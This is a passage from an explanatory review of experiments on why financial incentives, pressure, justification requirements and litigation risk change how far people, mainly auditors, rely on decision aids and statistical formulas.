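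Being told the correct answer is less useful when the outcome is hard to predict. W allowed almost perfect prediction, so an error usually meant that a participant had the wrong method and could improve by changing it. In the honours task, even the formula was wrong 30% of the time, so an error was poor evidence that the method needed changing.

Participants in the 1991 experiments were also at an earlier stage of learning than people with a decision aid, who have a good method from the start. Under the rule that generated the correct answers, someone who chose 380 every time would have missed by only about 113 on average. All six groups in the first experiment did worse than that over the two rounds, which means that most people were still searching for a method. The experiments therefore show that incentives can fail to help people who keep receiving bad scores, but they cannot show that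 incentives make people abandon reliable advice.

### How often incentives do harm

The main table in Camerer and Hogarth's broader review has 22 entries in which incentives improved average performance, 27 in which they made no difference and nine in which they made it worse. Incentives therefore harmed performance in about 16% of these 58 entries. The table's other entries cover tasks with no right answer, such as choosing between gambles, and experiments that changed something else along with the incentives.

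Only two of the nine harmful entries, the honours task and Ashton's aided auditors, involved a decision aid. These appear to be the only experiments in the table that gave people one, and accuracy fell in both. If incentives made no real difference, accuracy would still fall in both by chance about a quarter of the time. The table includes no repeat of either experiment.

Three of the nine harmful entries come from experiments that also appear among the helpful ones, because incentives improved performance in one version of the task and worsened it in another. Two come from Ashton's and the 1991 experiments, and the third comes from a 1962 study by Glucksberg, who offered prizes for solving a practical puzzle quickly. When the materials gave a helpful visual clue, people offered prizes solved the puzzle faster than those who were not. Without the clue, people offered prizes took 11.1 minutes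 on average, compared with 7.4 for the others, and fewer of them solved it.

Results for prediction tasks look worse than the overall count. Camerer and Hogarth also sort the results by type of task, and predictions based on several facts are the only type of judgment task in their list with more harmful results (four) than helpful ones (two). But the two helpful results appear to come from the other halves of Ashton's experiment and the 1991 one, so the category includes very few studies.

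In at least one of the remaining cases where incentives did harm, people kept using a method after it had stopped working. In a 1979 experiment by McGraw and McCullers, participants solved nine similar puzzles about measuring water with jugs and then a tenth that needed a different approach. Those with incentives took 289 seconds to solve the tenth, compared with 181 for those without. People who override a reliable formula make the opposite mistake. The general claim that incentives harm judgment fits both mistakes, so it can't be used to predict whether a motivated auditor will drop an aid too soon or keep following it too long.

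Camerer and Hogarth did not sample these studies systematically. They included studies they knew of or came across, along with every article that varied incentives in four leading economics journals between 1990 and 1998. Many of the experiments with "no effect" may have been too small to detect one. Camerer and Hogarth also counted results like the 1991 exacting condition as harmful, although the drop was not significant. Their proportions are therefore a poor guide to how often incentives do harm in general.

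Their review also describes a more systematic analysis by Jenkins and colleagues (1998) of 47 studies of financial incentives from applied psychology journals. Forty-one studies measured how much work people produced, and most found that incentives significantly increased it. Only six measured the quality of the work, and they found quite weak effects. Success at predicting bond ratings or detecting fraud depends on quality, so the strong evidence that pay raises output is little help in judging whether it would make an auditor more accurate, with or without an aid.

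The students in the honours task were competing for small sums, but Camerer and Hogarth's findings give little reason to think larger prizes would have changed the result. Most of the effects in the studies they collected appeared when researchers moved from no incentive to a small one. Raising a modest incentive further was more likely to make no difference.

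## Why would trying harder lead people away from a good aid?

Good decision aids often go unused outside the laboratory too. Sieck and Arkes describe a formula that Corey and Merenstein published in 1987 to help emergency physicians recognise acute heart disease. The formula was highly accurate, but once the researchers made it optional, physicians used it on only 2.8% of patients. *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making* (Burton, Stein and Jensen, 2020) examined 61 articles on this reluctance and sorted the proposed causes into five themes, including users' expectations and expertise, their autonomy, and their incentives.

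Many of these causes can't on their own explain why reliance would fall further when people have more reason to do well. A dislike of formulas, for example, would keep reliance low with or without a prize. The drop in aided accuracy was small in both original incentive experiments and may not be real. If it is real, at least five things could explain it: misdirected effort, stress, overconfidence, an unwillingness to accept errors, and the way Ashton awarded the prize.

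### Misdirected effort

Camerer and Hogarth explain the effects of incentives in terms from the economics of production, treating mental effort as labour and know-how as capital. Payment can increase effort immediately, but know-how takes days or years to build, far longer than an experiment lasts. Extra effort therefore helps only when people already have the skills the task requires.

In a 1992 experiment, Libby and Lipe tested people's memory for 28 controls that accountants look for when auditing a firm. Some participants received a flat fee, while others earned money for each correct item. Those with incentives worked about three minutes longer, but the extra effort improved recall much more than recognition. They recalled 12.0 items, compared with 9.8 for the flat-fee group. When participants only had to recognise the items on a list, the scores were 16.3 and 15.8.

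Extra effort may worsen the predictions of someone who has a good formula. Copying the formula's answer takes almost no work, so a person who wants to work harder can do little except look for cases where the formula is wrong. In Camerer and Hogarth's interpretation of the honours task, students with incentives tried harder by adding their own judgment to the formula or ignoring it, which made their predictions worse. They acknowledge that the experiment did not measure effort directly.

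Bonner and Sprinkle divide effort into four components. Three concern the current task: what a person works on (direction), for how long (duration) and how hard (intensity). The fourth, strategy development, is effort spent on finding a better method, which they expect to reduce performance in the short run and improve it in the long run. An auditor who tries out personal rules for spotting a formula's mistakes is developing a strategy. Twenty predictions, as in the honours task, are enough for this experimenting to reduce performance but probably too few for it to improve performance. If so, the harm should shrink over a longer period with good feedback.

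The effort explanation also implies that people who work harder and rely less on an aid should do worse if the aid is better than they are, and better if it is worse. Recent results fit the second half of this prediction. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), where the AI advice could be wrong, participants with money at stake requested it less often and gave more correct answers.

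Financial incentives can also increase reliance on an aid. Agency theory, a standard economic account that Bonner and Sprinkle describe, assumes that people want more money and less effort. Someone with those motives should copy a good formula every time, because copying takes the least work and earns the most on average. Incentives should therefore increase reliance. In a large experiment reported in *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues gave almost 1,500 people an algorithm's advice on a price estimation task. Participants with financial incentives relied on the algorithm more than those with fixed pay.

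People who try harder are therefore unlikely to abandon an aid unless they also believe they can improve on it. Expectancy theory, which Bonner and Sprinkle also review, holds that motivation depends on both how much people value an outcome and how strongly they expect effort to produce it. A bonus makes a correct answer more valuable to everyone, but it gives people a reason to second-guess a formula only if they expect doing so to improve their answers.

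Experiments without a fallible aid support this distinction. In *Can Cognitive Discovery Be Incentivized With Money?*, Osborn Popp, Newell and colleagues (2025) asked people to work out the rule that divided eight cards of different shapes, sizes and colours into two groups. Participants could win a bonus of up to $10. Across five experiments, larger incentives did not help them find the rule. In a sixth, the researchers displayed the rule and asked which group had more members among 24 cards. Incentives then had a large effect on response time and a small effect on performance.

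People in the sixth experiment knew that the rule was always correct, so the sensible way to try harder was to apply it more carefully. The formula in the honours task was wrong 30% of the time, so people could also try to work out when it was wrong. Together, the results suggest that incentives may strengthen reliance on a rule that people consider certain and weaken reliance on one they know is fallible. Nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of rule in a single experiment.

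Effort remains a leading explanation in this literature for why motivated people override good aids. The journal version of Greiner's *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* cites Samuels and Whitecotton's 2011 paper, *An effort based analysis of the paradoxical effects of incentives on decision-aided performance*, alongside the experiments by Ashton and by Arkes and his co-authors.

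### Pressure and arousal

High stakes may make people tense as well as hard-working. Arousal theory, which Bonner and Sprinkle trace to Yerkes and Dodson (1908), describes an inverted U-shaped relationship between arousal and performance. Effort and performance increase as arousal rises to a moderate level, but beyond that people become anxious and performance declines. Camerer and Hogarth give the example of professional basketball players, who make a significantly smaller share of their free throws in playoff games than in the regular season.

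An aid might add to the pressure by giving auditors a standard to beat. If so, auditors with an aid might already be near the level of pressure at which they perform best. Adding money, feedback or a duty to justify their ratings would then push them past that level and make their performance worse. Auditors without an aid would start under less pressure, so the same additions would help them.

This explanation covers all of Ashton's results with one mechanism. It explains why three different pressures each raised accuracy without the aid and lowered it with the aid. It could also explain why incentives made aided auditors' scores vary more, since people differ in how much pressure they can tolerate.

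But an aid might just as easily relieve pressure. A formula gives an anxious auditor a respectable answer to fall back on, which should leave more room for a prize to improve performance. Arousal theory doesn't specify which effect is larger. Unless researchers measure arousal separately, they can fit the theory to almost any result by choosing where on the curve each group started. Pupil size is one possible measure. Kahneman and Peavler, in a 1969 experiment that Camerer and Hogarth review, found that people's pupils widened slightly more when a correct answer was worth five cents than when it was worth one.

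Ten cents per prediction is also unlikely to have made students in the honours task too anxious to use a formula. If stress caused the harm, performance should have been worse in the tournament than under the piece rate, because only one of 16 competitors could win. Camerer and Hogarth's table shows that it was slightly better.

A 1961 experiment by Miller and Estes raises a similar doubt. Nine-year-old boys had to tell apart two faces with different eyebrows. They made errors on 21% of trials when they earned nothing, 32% when they earned a few cents per trial and 34% when they earned about 50 times as much. Nearly all the increase in errors came with the smaller payment. If performance suffered only under strong pressure, most of the increase should have come with the larger one.

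Even a clear inverted U would not prove that arousal caused it. In a 1958 experiment by Atkinson, participants did arithmetic and drawing tasks for a prize, with different chances of winning.

| Who won the prize | Chance of winning | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 | 5% | 48.03 |
| Best of 3 | 33% | 51.39 |
| Best of 2 | 50% | 53.21 |
| Top 3 of 4 | 75% | 49.18 |

Scores peaked when the chance of winning was even. Stress might explain this, but people may also have calculated that trying harder makes the most difference when the contest is close. Hogarth and colleagues also found that performance rose and then fell as scoring became more severe, which they explained by how often people changed their methods. Boatsman and colleagues later tested the pressure explanation more directly, with auditors who faced penalties for wrong decisions.

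### Overconfidence

People may also override an aid because they overestimate their own judgment. Earlier evidence showed only that overconfidence and neglect of an aid go together. For example, Whitecotton (1996) found that financial analysts who were more confident before an earnings forecasting task relied less on a decision aid during it, but confident analysts may differ from others in many ways. Sieck and Arkes therefore set out to test whether overconfidence causes the neglect.

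Participants in the three experiments played a new attorney who had to predict whether potential jurors thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end their own life. The jurors were real people who had answered a national survey. Participants saw each juror's age, political affiliation, alcohol use, attendance at religious services and views on premarital sex. They then made a prediction and stated how likely it was to be right, from 50% to 100%.

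Participants could also click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction. The researchers told them that the equation had been right for 77% of the people whose answers were used to build it, and might do slightly worse on new people. It was right for 74% of the jurors in the experiments. Participants judged a first set of jurors, during which some participants received various kinds of feedback, and then a second set of 60 without feedback. The table shows what participants with access to the equation did in the second set.

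| Experiment | Feedback or prompts in the first set | Cases in which they looked at the equation | Answers that matched it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 43% | About 80% | 65% |
| 1 | Correct answers | 30% | About 80% | 65% |
| 2 | Correct answers | 29% | 81% | 67% |
| 2 | Correct answers and monitoring prompts | 39% | 83% | 67% |
| 2 | Correct answers and a calibration graph | 26% | 81% | 67% |
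| 2 | All three | 48% | 86% | 68% |
| 3 | None | 48% | 78% | 64% |
| 3 | Fuller calibration feedback | 68% | 87% | 68% |

No group came close to 74%. In the first experiment, with 114 participants, those without the equation were right 61% or 62% of the time, so having it available helped a little. But people would have done better still by consulting it every time, or even by looking only at a juror's views on premarital sex, which gave the right answer in 70% of cases.

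Participants in the first experiment also estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. The researchers pointed out that one or the other had to be right in these cases, so the estimates for the participant and the equation had to add up to 100%. Participants without feedback put their own accuracy at 61%, and those with feedback at 49%. The true figure was about 25% in both groups.

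These numbers account for almost all of the lost accuracy. Participants departed from the equation in about 20% of cases. They were right in a quarter of those, and the equation was right in the rest. The departures should therefore have lowered accuracy by about 0.20 × (75% − 25%), or ten percentage points, from 74% to 64%, which is close to the participants' actual accuracy of 65%.

Sieck and Arkes then tried to reduce the overconfidence. Telling people the correct answer after each juror in the first set did not make them less overconfident about individual cases in the second set. The second experiment, with 148 participants, added two remedies. The researchers asked some participants after every 40 cases whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. They showed others a graph comparing their average confidence with their accuracy.

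The prompts led people to look at the equation more often but did not reduce overconfidence and barely changed the number of correct answers. Sieck and Arkes suggest that monitoring may have worked by making people familiar with the equation, since they had to look at it to know when they disagreed with it. The graph had no apparent effect.

The third experiment, with 75 participants, used a more demanding version of the graph. People had to recall their average confidence and accuracy from memory, state whether they had been overconfident and work out how far they should adjust. This time the remedy worked. People who used the graph looked at the equation in 68% of cases, compared with 48% for the control group, and were right 68% of the time, compared with 64%. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from ten percentage points to six.

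This is good evidence that overconfidence contributes to neglect, although the link is less direct than it looks. Average confidence was 74% in both groups, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed because people became more accurate. Sieck and Arkes argue that the feedback first lowered people's confidence, which led them to use the equation. The equation's stated confidence then raised theirs again. In a separate check without the equation, the same feedback lowered average confidence from 74.6% to 71.1% and left accuracy roughly unchanged. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on a small drop in confidence in a different group.

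The control group was ten points less accurate than the equation, and fuller feedback closed only four points of that gap. Participants who received this feedback still believed they had been right in 54% of the cases where they disagreed with the equation, when they had been right in about 20%.

Overconfidence can explain the results with incentives only if incentives make people more confident, and these experiments did not test that. Participants in the second experiment received $10 regardless of their accuracy. They looked at the equation about as often as participants in the matching condition of the first experiment, who had received course credit (29% and 30%). Sieck and Arkes note that a lack of motivation does not explain well why participants neglected the equation, because a lazy participant could have copied the equation and ignored the jurors' profiles.

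Pressure could plausibly increase confidence, because someone who studies a case for longer will find more reasons for an answer and may feel surer of it whether or not the reasons are good. Koriat and colleagues proposed in 1980 that people are overconfident partly because they give more weight to reasons that support their answer than to reasons against it. In their experiment, people who wrote down reasons on both sides became less overconfident, though Fischhoff and MacGregor did not find the same benefit in a forecasting task two years later. Writing a justification that gives only the reasons for an answer might increase overconfidence, which would fit Ashton's finding that auditors who had to justify their ratings relied less on the aid.

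The effect of feedback is harder to explain by overconfidence. If overconfidence were the main cause, feedback that exposed people's mistakes should have increased reliance. In Sieck and Arkes's first experiment, people who had received feedback gave lower estimates of their own accuracy afterwards, but they looked at the equation somewhat less often than the others. That difference was not significant. Ashton's auditors also relied on their aid less when they received feedback.

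### Refusing to accept a known error rate

A person who always follows an aid that is right 70% of the time accepts that 30% of their answers will be wrong. This can feel like giving up, especially to someone who is trying hard. They may be tempted to override the aid in about 30% of cases instead, to match its error rate.

When there are two possible answers, a user who overrides the aid in 30 of 100 cases without being able to tell which cases are the errors lowers accuracy from 70% to 58%. The user keeps 49 of the aid's 70 correct answers and corrects only nine of its 30 errors.

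Einhorn (1986) offered an early theory of why people resist this arithmetic. As *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) summarises it, people believe that algorithms will necessarily make errors but that humans can be perfect. A formula that is right 70% of the time then looks certain to fail in 30% of cases, while their own judgment offers at least the hope of getting every case right.

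The same mistake occurs in a much simpler task called probability matching, in which participants guess which of two lights will come on next. If red comes on at random 60% of the time, it is best to guess red every time, but many people guess red only somewhat more often than green. Camerer and Hogarth report that incentives reduce this mistake. In a 1964 experiment by Siegel and colleagues, people chose the likelier light 70% of the time when they earned nothing, 77% when they earned money for correct guesses and 93% under the strongest incentive.

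This is a serious problem for the idea that motivated people override an aid only because they can't accept its errors. If that were true, paying people should also have made their guesses in the lights task worse. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people vary their guesses partly because the task is boring, and that paying them makes them willing to put up with the boredom.

The difference may lie in how much information people have about each case. A person guessing the next light has no facts about the particular trial, so extra thought soon leads them to conclude that red is the best guess. Someone judging a bond or a student has several facts about the case and, if motivated, can nearly always find a reason why it might be an exception. One participant in Sieck and Arkes's experiments reported following gut instinct whenever it differed from the equation and using the equation only when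 they had "absolutely no clue".

If this is right, incentives should make people follow a fallible aid more closely when cases have no distinguishing details and less closely when they have many. A researcher could test this by giving all participants the same recommendations from a formula but showing only half of the participants the facts of each case.

Error intolerance may better explain the effect of feedback. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people chose whether to tie their earnings to an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. People who had seen the algorithm perform were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who made the same mistake.

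Auditors who received feedback may have reacted the same way, if the feedback let them see when the formula was wrong. But the auditors who competed for a prize received no feedback, so they could not have stopped trusting the formula because they saw it make errors. Feedback and incentives may therefore reduce reliance for different reasons, even though their effects on the scores look similar.

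### When a prize makes overriding rational

Overriding a good aid may not be a mistake in a tournament, though all the explanations so far treat it as one. Ashton paid only the top two of 51 auditors, so an auditor who wanted the money needed an exceptional score, and a good average score earned nothing.

Suppose 50 of the 51 competitors follow the aid on every bond, so they all get the same score. If the last auditor follows it too, all 51 tie. If the researcher then breaks the tie at random, each has a 2 in 51 chance of a prize, or about 4%.

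Now suppose that the last auditor overrides the aid on one bond. The aid has a 0.4 chance of being right about this bond, and the auditor's alternative has a 0.2 chance. There are three possible results:

- The auditor is right (probability 0.2), finishes one point ahead of everyone and is certain to win a prize.
- The aid is right (probability 0.4), so the auditor finishes last and wins nothing.
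- Both are wrong (probability 0.4), so all 51 tie again and the auditor has a 2 in 51 chance.

The chance of a prize is therefore 0.2 + 0.4 × 2/51, or about 22%. The override lowers the expected number of correct answers by 0.2, but it makes the auditor more than five times as likely to win. With a prize of $120.96, expected winnings rise from about $4.74 to $26.09.

The other auditors can reason in the same way. If all 51 make one such override, each again has a 2 in 51 chance of finishing in the top two, and each has given up 0.2 correct answers on average without improving those odds. But an auditor who goes back to following the aid has practically no chance of finishing in the top two, because about ten of the others will gain a point from their override. A firm that rewarded its auditors this way would give them an incentive to make less accurate judgments.

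Gambling of this kind would also help explain why the aided auditors' scores were more spread out when there was a prize. The unaided auditors' scores were less spread out, which is a problem for this explanation. But they had no common recommendation to depart from, so a deliberate gamble would have been less obviously useful to them.

The example probably exaggerates the temptation to override the formula in Ashton's experiment. Even without a prize, the aided auditors' scores varied. Among 50 rivals with an average score of 6.38 and a variance of 1.85, the second-highest score would usually be about nine. An auditor who could get seven right by following the formula would need at least two successful overrides to match that. If each override had a 0.2 chance of success, two would both succeed only 4% of the time. Overriding the formula might still be the best way to win, but it would gain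 the auditor much less than in the example.

Camerer and Hogarth note that, in theory, tournaments should encourage risk-taking, but researchers have not tested this carefully. They also cite a broader review by Bonner, Young and Hastie (1996), which found little systematic difference between piece rates, tournaments and other incentive schemes. This is some evidence against a large effect from gambling, although gambling would be pointless in many of the tasks reviewed.

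The prize scheme explains only the tournament results. Under a piece rate, an override that is probably wrong lowers expected pay, yet students on the piece rate in the honours task also seem to have used the formula less. Ashton's auditors who received feedback or had to justify their ratings also relied less on the aid, though they were not competing for a prize.

### Telling the explanations apart

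The evidence shows that the prize scheme is not a complete explanation, and that disappointment at seeing the aid fail does not explain the behavior of the auditors who competed without feedback, though either could still contribute. Overconfidence is the only one of the five causes for which researchers have deliberately reduced the cause and then seen reliance on an aid increase. That makes it the best-supported explanation for why people neglect aids in general, but not for why a bonus would make them neglect an aid more.

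Misdirected effort and arousal are the hardest explanations to separate, because both predict lower accuracy and more varied scores among people with an aid. However, misdirected effort should make people take longer over each case and depart from the aid for reasons connected with the facts in front of them, whereas too much arousal should make their answers more erratic. Hogarth and colleagues measured how much people's answers varied for reasons unrelated to the evidence, and a similar measure would help here. The average scores that survive from the original experiments can't be used to separate the two explanations.

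Effort, overconfidence and error intolerance may work together. An auditor might dislike the formula's error rate, believe they can spot the errors, and look for them only when there is a reason to make the effort. If so, incentives would reduce reliance on the formula among people who overrate their own judgment and increase it among people who don't, which could reconcile the older experiments with Greiner's.

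An experiment could test this by combining a piece rate with the calibration feedback from Sieck and Arkes's third experiment. If incentives lowered reliance only among people who had not received the feedback, overconfidence would be a necessary part of the explanation, while an equal drop in both groups would make stress more plausible. Such experiments are rare. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of studies in which people make decisions with AI, found that only 12 of 97 papers discussed the possible effects of their incentives.

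## Do justification, penalties and legal liability push auditors away from an aid or towards it?

Supervisors review auditors' files, regulators inspect some of those files, and investors who lose money may sue. Researchers have imitated these pressures in experiments by asking auditors to explain their judgments, penalising them for mistakes, or telling them that a client's audit could lead to a lawsuit. The results conflict. In Ashton's 1990 experiment, auditors relied on an aid less when they had to justify their ratings, but in later experiments auditors who expected a lawsuit relied on an aid far more.

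### Explaining every judgment

In *Effects of Justification and a Mechanical Aid on Judgment Performance* (1992), Ashton gave 59 auditors another bond-rating task. According to Hayes, having to justify their judgments and having the aid each improved the auditors' accuracy and consistency, and those who had the aid relied on it.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In 1990 too, justification helped auditors who lacked the aid and reduced accuracy only among those who had it. The 1992 results would contradict that drop only if auditors with both the aid and a justification requirement did at least as well as those with the aid alone, and Hayes does not report that comparison. If Ashton again tested every combination, the 59 auditors in 1992 would also make only about 15 per group, even fewer than in 1990.

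Jones, Brown and Wheeler (2001), in *The effect of justification type on agreement with a decision aid*, tested justification requirements with and without an aid. Some participants did not have to justify anything, some had to justify every judgment, and some had to justify only the judgments that disagreed with the aid. Having to justify every judgment improved performance when participants had no aid, but when they had one, it neither improved performance nor increased their agreement with the aid.

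Justification has now helped people in three experiments, at least when they worked without an aid, but the harm to people with an aid did not recur. The 2001 result matches the weaker reading of Ashton's 1990 scores, that pressure helps people without an aid but does not help those who have one.

People who know they must explain a judgment tend to use more facts, including irrelevant ones. Without an aid, using more of the relevant facts can offset the harm from using irrelevant ones. A good formula has already combined the relevant facts, so looking at the case again mostly turns up reasons to depart from the formula. Whether people act on those reasons may depend on how good the formula seems and who will read the explanation.

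The effect of requiring justification may also depend on the kind of explanation auditors have to write. Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003), in *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos*, compared three formats, which they called supporting, balanced and component memos. The auditors worked on a case based on a real client that had experienced fraud, and the format could affect their judgments. Two experiments that both required written justification may therefore have asked for quite different things. An auditor who has to list the reasons for a bond rating needs something to say about the company beyond the score the formula gave.

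### Explaining only the disagreements

The third condition in the 2001 experiment required people to justify only their disagreements with the aid. This made them agree with it more in all conditions, the opposite of the effect Ashton found.

The most likely reason is that when people must explain only their disagreements with the aid, overriding it takes an extra paragraph of writing, so they drop the overrides they care about least. When they must explain every judgment, following the aid and overriding it take about the same amount of writing.

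More agreement does not guarantee more accuracy, and Jones and colleagues found only partial support for the idea that this requirement led to better performance than justifying everything. The gain depends on which overrides people give up. Take Sieck and Arkes's equation, which was right 74% of the time, and users who override it in 20% of cases, are right in a quarter of those and so end up at 64%. Suppose a duty to justify disagreements halves the overrides:

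- If people drop overrides at random, accuracy rises to 69%.
- If they drop mostly bad overrides, so that the equation is right in 90% of the dropped cases and 60% of the rest, accuracy rises to 72%.
- If they drop mostly good ones, with those two percentages reversed, accuracy rises only to 66%.

The last case is possible because a sound hunch can be hard to put into words. An auditor who has noticed that a finance director is evasive, for example, may have useful private information but struggle to document it in a form that a reviewer would accept. Even a badly targeted reduction in overrides improves accuracy a little when the aid is this much better than its users, but the same justification requirement could lower accuracy if the aid were poor.

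### Penalties for wrong decisions

Boatsman, Moeckel and Pei (1997), in *The Effects of Decision Consequences on Auditors' Reliance on Decision Aids*, attached penalties to auditors' mistakes. The auditors considered the likelihood of management fraud and chose an audit plan. They then saw a computerised aid's fraud prediction and chose a plan again.

This two-step design separates two kinds of nonreliance that a final score would combine. Some auditors start with a plan that agrees with the aid and then move away from its recommendation. Others start with a plan that disagrees with the aid and keep that plan.

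Auditors who ignore an aid that disagrees with them prefer their own answer, perhaps out of overconfidence, and might have ignored the aid even without penalties. Shifting away from an aid that agrees with them is much odder, since its agreement is a reason to keep their plan. Overconfidence can't explain the shift, because they are abandoning their own first judgment as well as the aid's.

The pressure account fits the second behaviour better. Someone anxious about a penalty may second-guess a sound answer, or suspect a trap because the aid's agreement makes the case seem too easy. Arousal theory predicts such erratic changes. It is less useful for explaining why some auditors stick to their first plan.

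The share of auditors who first agree with the aid and then shift away from it also gives a rough measure of how erratic auditors are. Suppose there are two possible plans and 10% of auditors would change theirs on a second look, whatever the aid predicted. Then about 10% of those who first agreed with the aid will end up disagreeing with it, and about 10% of those who first disagreed will end up agreeing, as though the aid had persuaded them. Penalties that make auditors more erratic could therefore raise apparent reliance among those who first disagreed with the aid and lower it among those who first agreed.

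Plans and predictions can also differ under penalties for a more sensible reason. The aid predicts whether there is fraud, but the auditor has to choose how much checking to do. Suppose the chance of fraud is 20%, and the penalty is 10 points for missing a fraud and one point for an unnecessarily thorough audit. The expected penalty is then 2 points for the standard plan (0.2 × 10) and only 0.8 for the thorough plan (0.8 × 1). The auditor should choose the thorough plan even though the aid is right that fraud is unlikely. With these penalties, the thorough plan is better whenever the chance of fraud is above one in eleven.

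But if the auditor knew the penalties from the start, this reasoning applies to the first plan as much as to the second. It can explain why a plan is more cautious than the aid's prediction seems to warrant, but not why an auditor would change a plan after learning that the aid agreed with it.

Later researchers disagree about the direction of the 1997 paper's main result. Hayes reports that auditors tended to ignore the aid's recommendation under the penalty scheme. *The Effect of Time Pressure, Task Complexity and Litigation Risk*, an experiment with auditors at two of the four largest accounting firms, cites the 1997 paper for the opposite finding, that auditors rely on aids more when an audit failure would cost more. It also cites the honours experiment by Arkes and his co-authors as evidence that higher stakes increase reliance, although Camerer and Hogarth report that students with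 incentives used the formula less. Hayes describes the penalty scheme in more detail and is probably more reliable, but the conflict is a reason not to rely much on the direction of the 1997 result alone.

*Decision aid reliance* (2011) tested two theories of how pressure to perform affects reliance on an aid. In the experiment, 403 students faced one of four levels of pressure and had an aid that was right 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Under "pressure-induced rationality", people who need to do well turn to the aid because it is their best option, so more pressure means more reliance. Arousal theory predicts that reliance first rises and then falls as pressure increases.

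Arousal theory mostly explained the results for every aid except the one that was right 90% of the time. Reliance rose to a peak as the researchers added pressure, and further increases could eventually lower it. This could reconcile opposite findings, since one experiment may have applied moderate pressure and another too much. Testing four levels of pressure also gives better evidence for an inverted U than Ashton's two levels, which could not show both a rise and a fall.

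The design had only about 20 students in each of its 20 combinations of pressure and accuracy, though, which is few for locating a peak. Students under heavy pressure may also have relied on their own judgment because they thought an aid that was wrong in one case out of five was no longer good enough, rather than because they were stressed.

### The prospect of a lawsuit

The results for legal liability are more consistent, and they conflict with the 1990 finding. In *The Effect of Time Pressure, Task Complexity and Litigation Risk*, 235 auditors estimated how much of its customers' debt a large manufacturer would never collect, and said how much the company should adjust its accounts. They then saw a decision aid's estimate, were told that the aid had been right eight times out of ten, and could revise their answers.

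Some auditors read that a wrong judgment could have serious legal consequences. Others read a similar description in which the probability and cost of a lawsuit were a fraction as large. The researchers also varied the time limit and the complexity of the task. The complex version presented the figures in paragraphs rather than tables.

They measured reliance by how far each auditor moved towards the aid:

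reliance = (final adjustment − first adjustment) / (aid's adjustment − first adjustment)

An auditor who ignored the aid scored 0, and one who adopted its figure scored 1. The averages were as follows.

| Time pressure | Task | Low litigation risk | High litigation risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Simple | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Low | Complex | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| High | Simple | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| High | Complex | 0.69 | 0.92 |

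Overall, average reliance was 0.66 when litigation risk was high and 0.37 when it was low. Time pressure had a larger effect, with average reliance of 0.73 under the short time limit and 0.31 without it. The short limit was two standard deviations below the average time auditors needed in a pilot test, so most people could not have worked through the case as they normally would. This fits the idea that overriding an aid takes effort, because people who have no time to form their own view of a case have little basis for disagreeing with the aid.

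These effects are unusually large for experiments on judgment, and their size needs replication. The standard deviation among auditors in the same condition was only about 0.11, so litigation risk had an effect of more than 2.5 standard deviations. Ashton's prize, by comparison, raised unaided accuracy by about 0.6 standard deviations. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, an auditor who read about a high risk would rely on the aid more than a comparable auditor who read about a low risk around 97% of the time.

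Nobody in the experiment faced a lawsuit, and each auditor's participation earned a $50 donation to charity whatever they answered. Their answers may therefore reflect what they thought a prudent auditor ought to do. The task had no correct answer, so the results cannot show whether relying more on the aid made the auditors more accurate.

Gomaa, Hunton and Rose (2008), in *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance*, gave 118 audit practitioners an aid whose recommendation was deliberately unrealistic. The practitioners relied on it more when litigation risk was high and when control risk was high, meaning that the client's own checks were likely to miss errors. When both risks were high, reliance rose further while the practitioners' confidence in their judgments fell.

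An earlier version of the paper, *Auditors & Decision Aids*, reports that auditors who relied heavily on the aid had little confidence in their final decisions but believed that using it would help them defend those decisions in court. If so, they followed the aid for legal protection rather than because they thought it was right. This is overreliance, and it came from the kind of pressure that might be expected to make people careful. The evidence about motive comes from the auditors' own accounts, and they may have come up with some of these reasons afterwards.

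Caution alone could produce the same pattern. Investors sue auditors for missing a problem far more readily than for asking a company to set aside too much money, so an auditor who fears a lawsuit should prefer a larger adjustment. If the aid also recommends a larger one, the auditor will appear to rely on it more. In a 1999 experiment by Swinney, which Hayes describes, auditors judging a bank's reserves for bad loans relied too much on an expert system, especially when its output was negative. An experiment could separate the two motives by having the aid recommend a smaller adjustment than the auditor first chose. Fear of a lawsuit should then increase reliance only if auditors value the aid as a defence.

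The study of 235 auditors attributes the conflict between its results and Ashton's to his tournament and to the low "face validity" of his aid, which it puts at 50%, compared with 80% for its own. The tournament can't be the whole explanation, because feedback and justification also lowered reliance.

The aid's accuracy is a more likely explanation. The 80% figure is how often the newer aid had been right, so the 50% presumably means that Ashton's formula was right half the time. With four rating categories, that is twice as good as guessing, but it sounds like a coin toss, and an auditor might well hesitate to defend a rating by citing the formula.

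The figure also helps show whether the auditors were wrong to override the aid, which the 1990 averages left open. Auditors who had the aid and no added pressure got an average of 6.38 ratings right. A formula that was right half the time would get at least 6.5 right if there were 13 or more bonds. The unaided scores suggest there were at most 18. Overriding the aid therefore reduced the auditors' accuracy if there were 13 to 18 bonds, and improved it if there were fewer.

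Differences in the aids' accuracy do not fully explain the conflicting findings. Among the 403 students, reliance on an aid that was right 80% of the time eventually fell as pressure increased. The auditors in the litigation study had an equally accurate aid, but their reliance was highest, at 0.92, when all three pressures were high. Reliance may peak at a higher level of pressure for experienced auditors than for students, or reading about a lawsuit may have put less pressure on the auditors than the students faced.

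### How jurors and judges treat an override

Auditors who follow an aid for legal protection expect courts to look favourably on its use, and accounting firms have expected the same. Jennings, Kneer and Reckers (1993), in *The Significance of Audit Decision Aids and Precase Jurists' Attitudes*, describe firms adopting aids partly to give auditors a standard that the firm could defend in court. They warn that auditors who do not follow such a standard may face legal consequences. A lawyer can ask why an auditor disregarded an aid that the firm provided.

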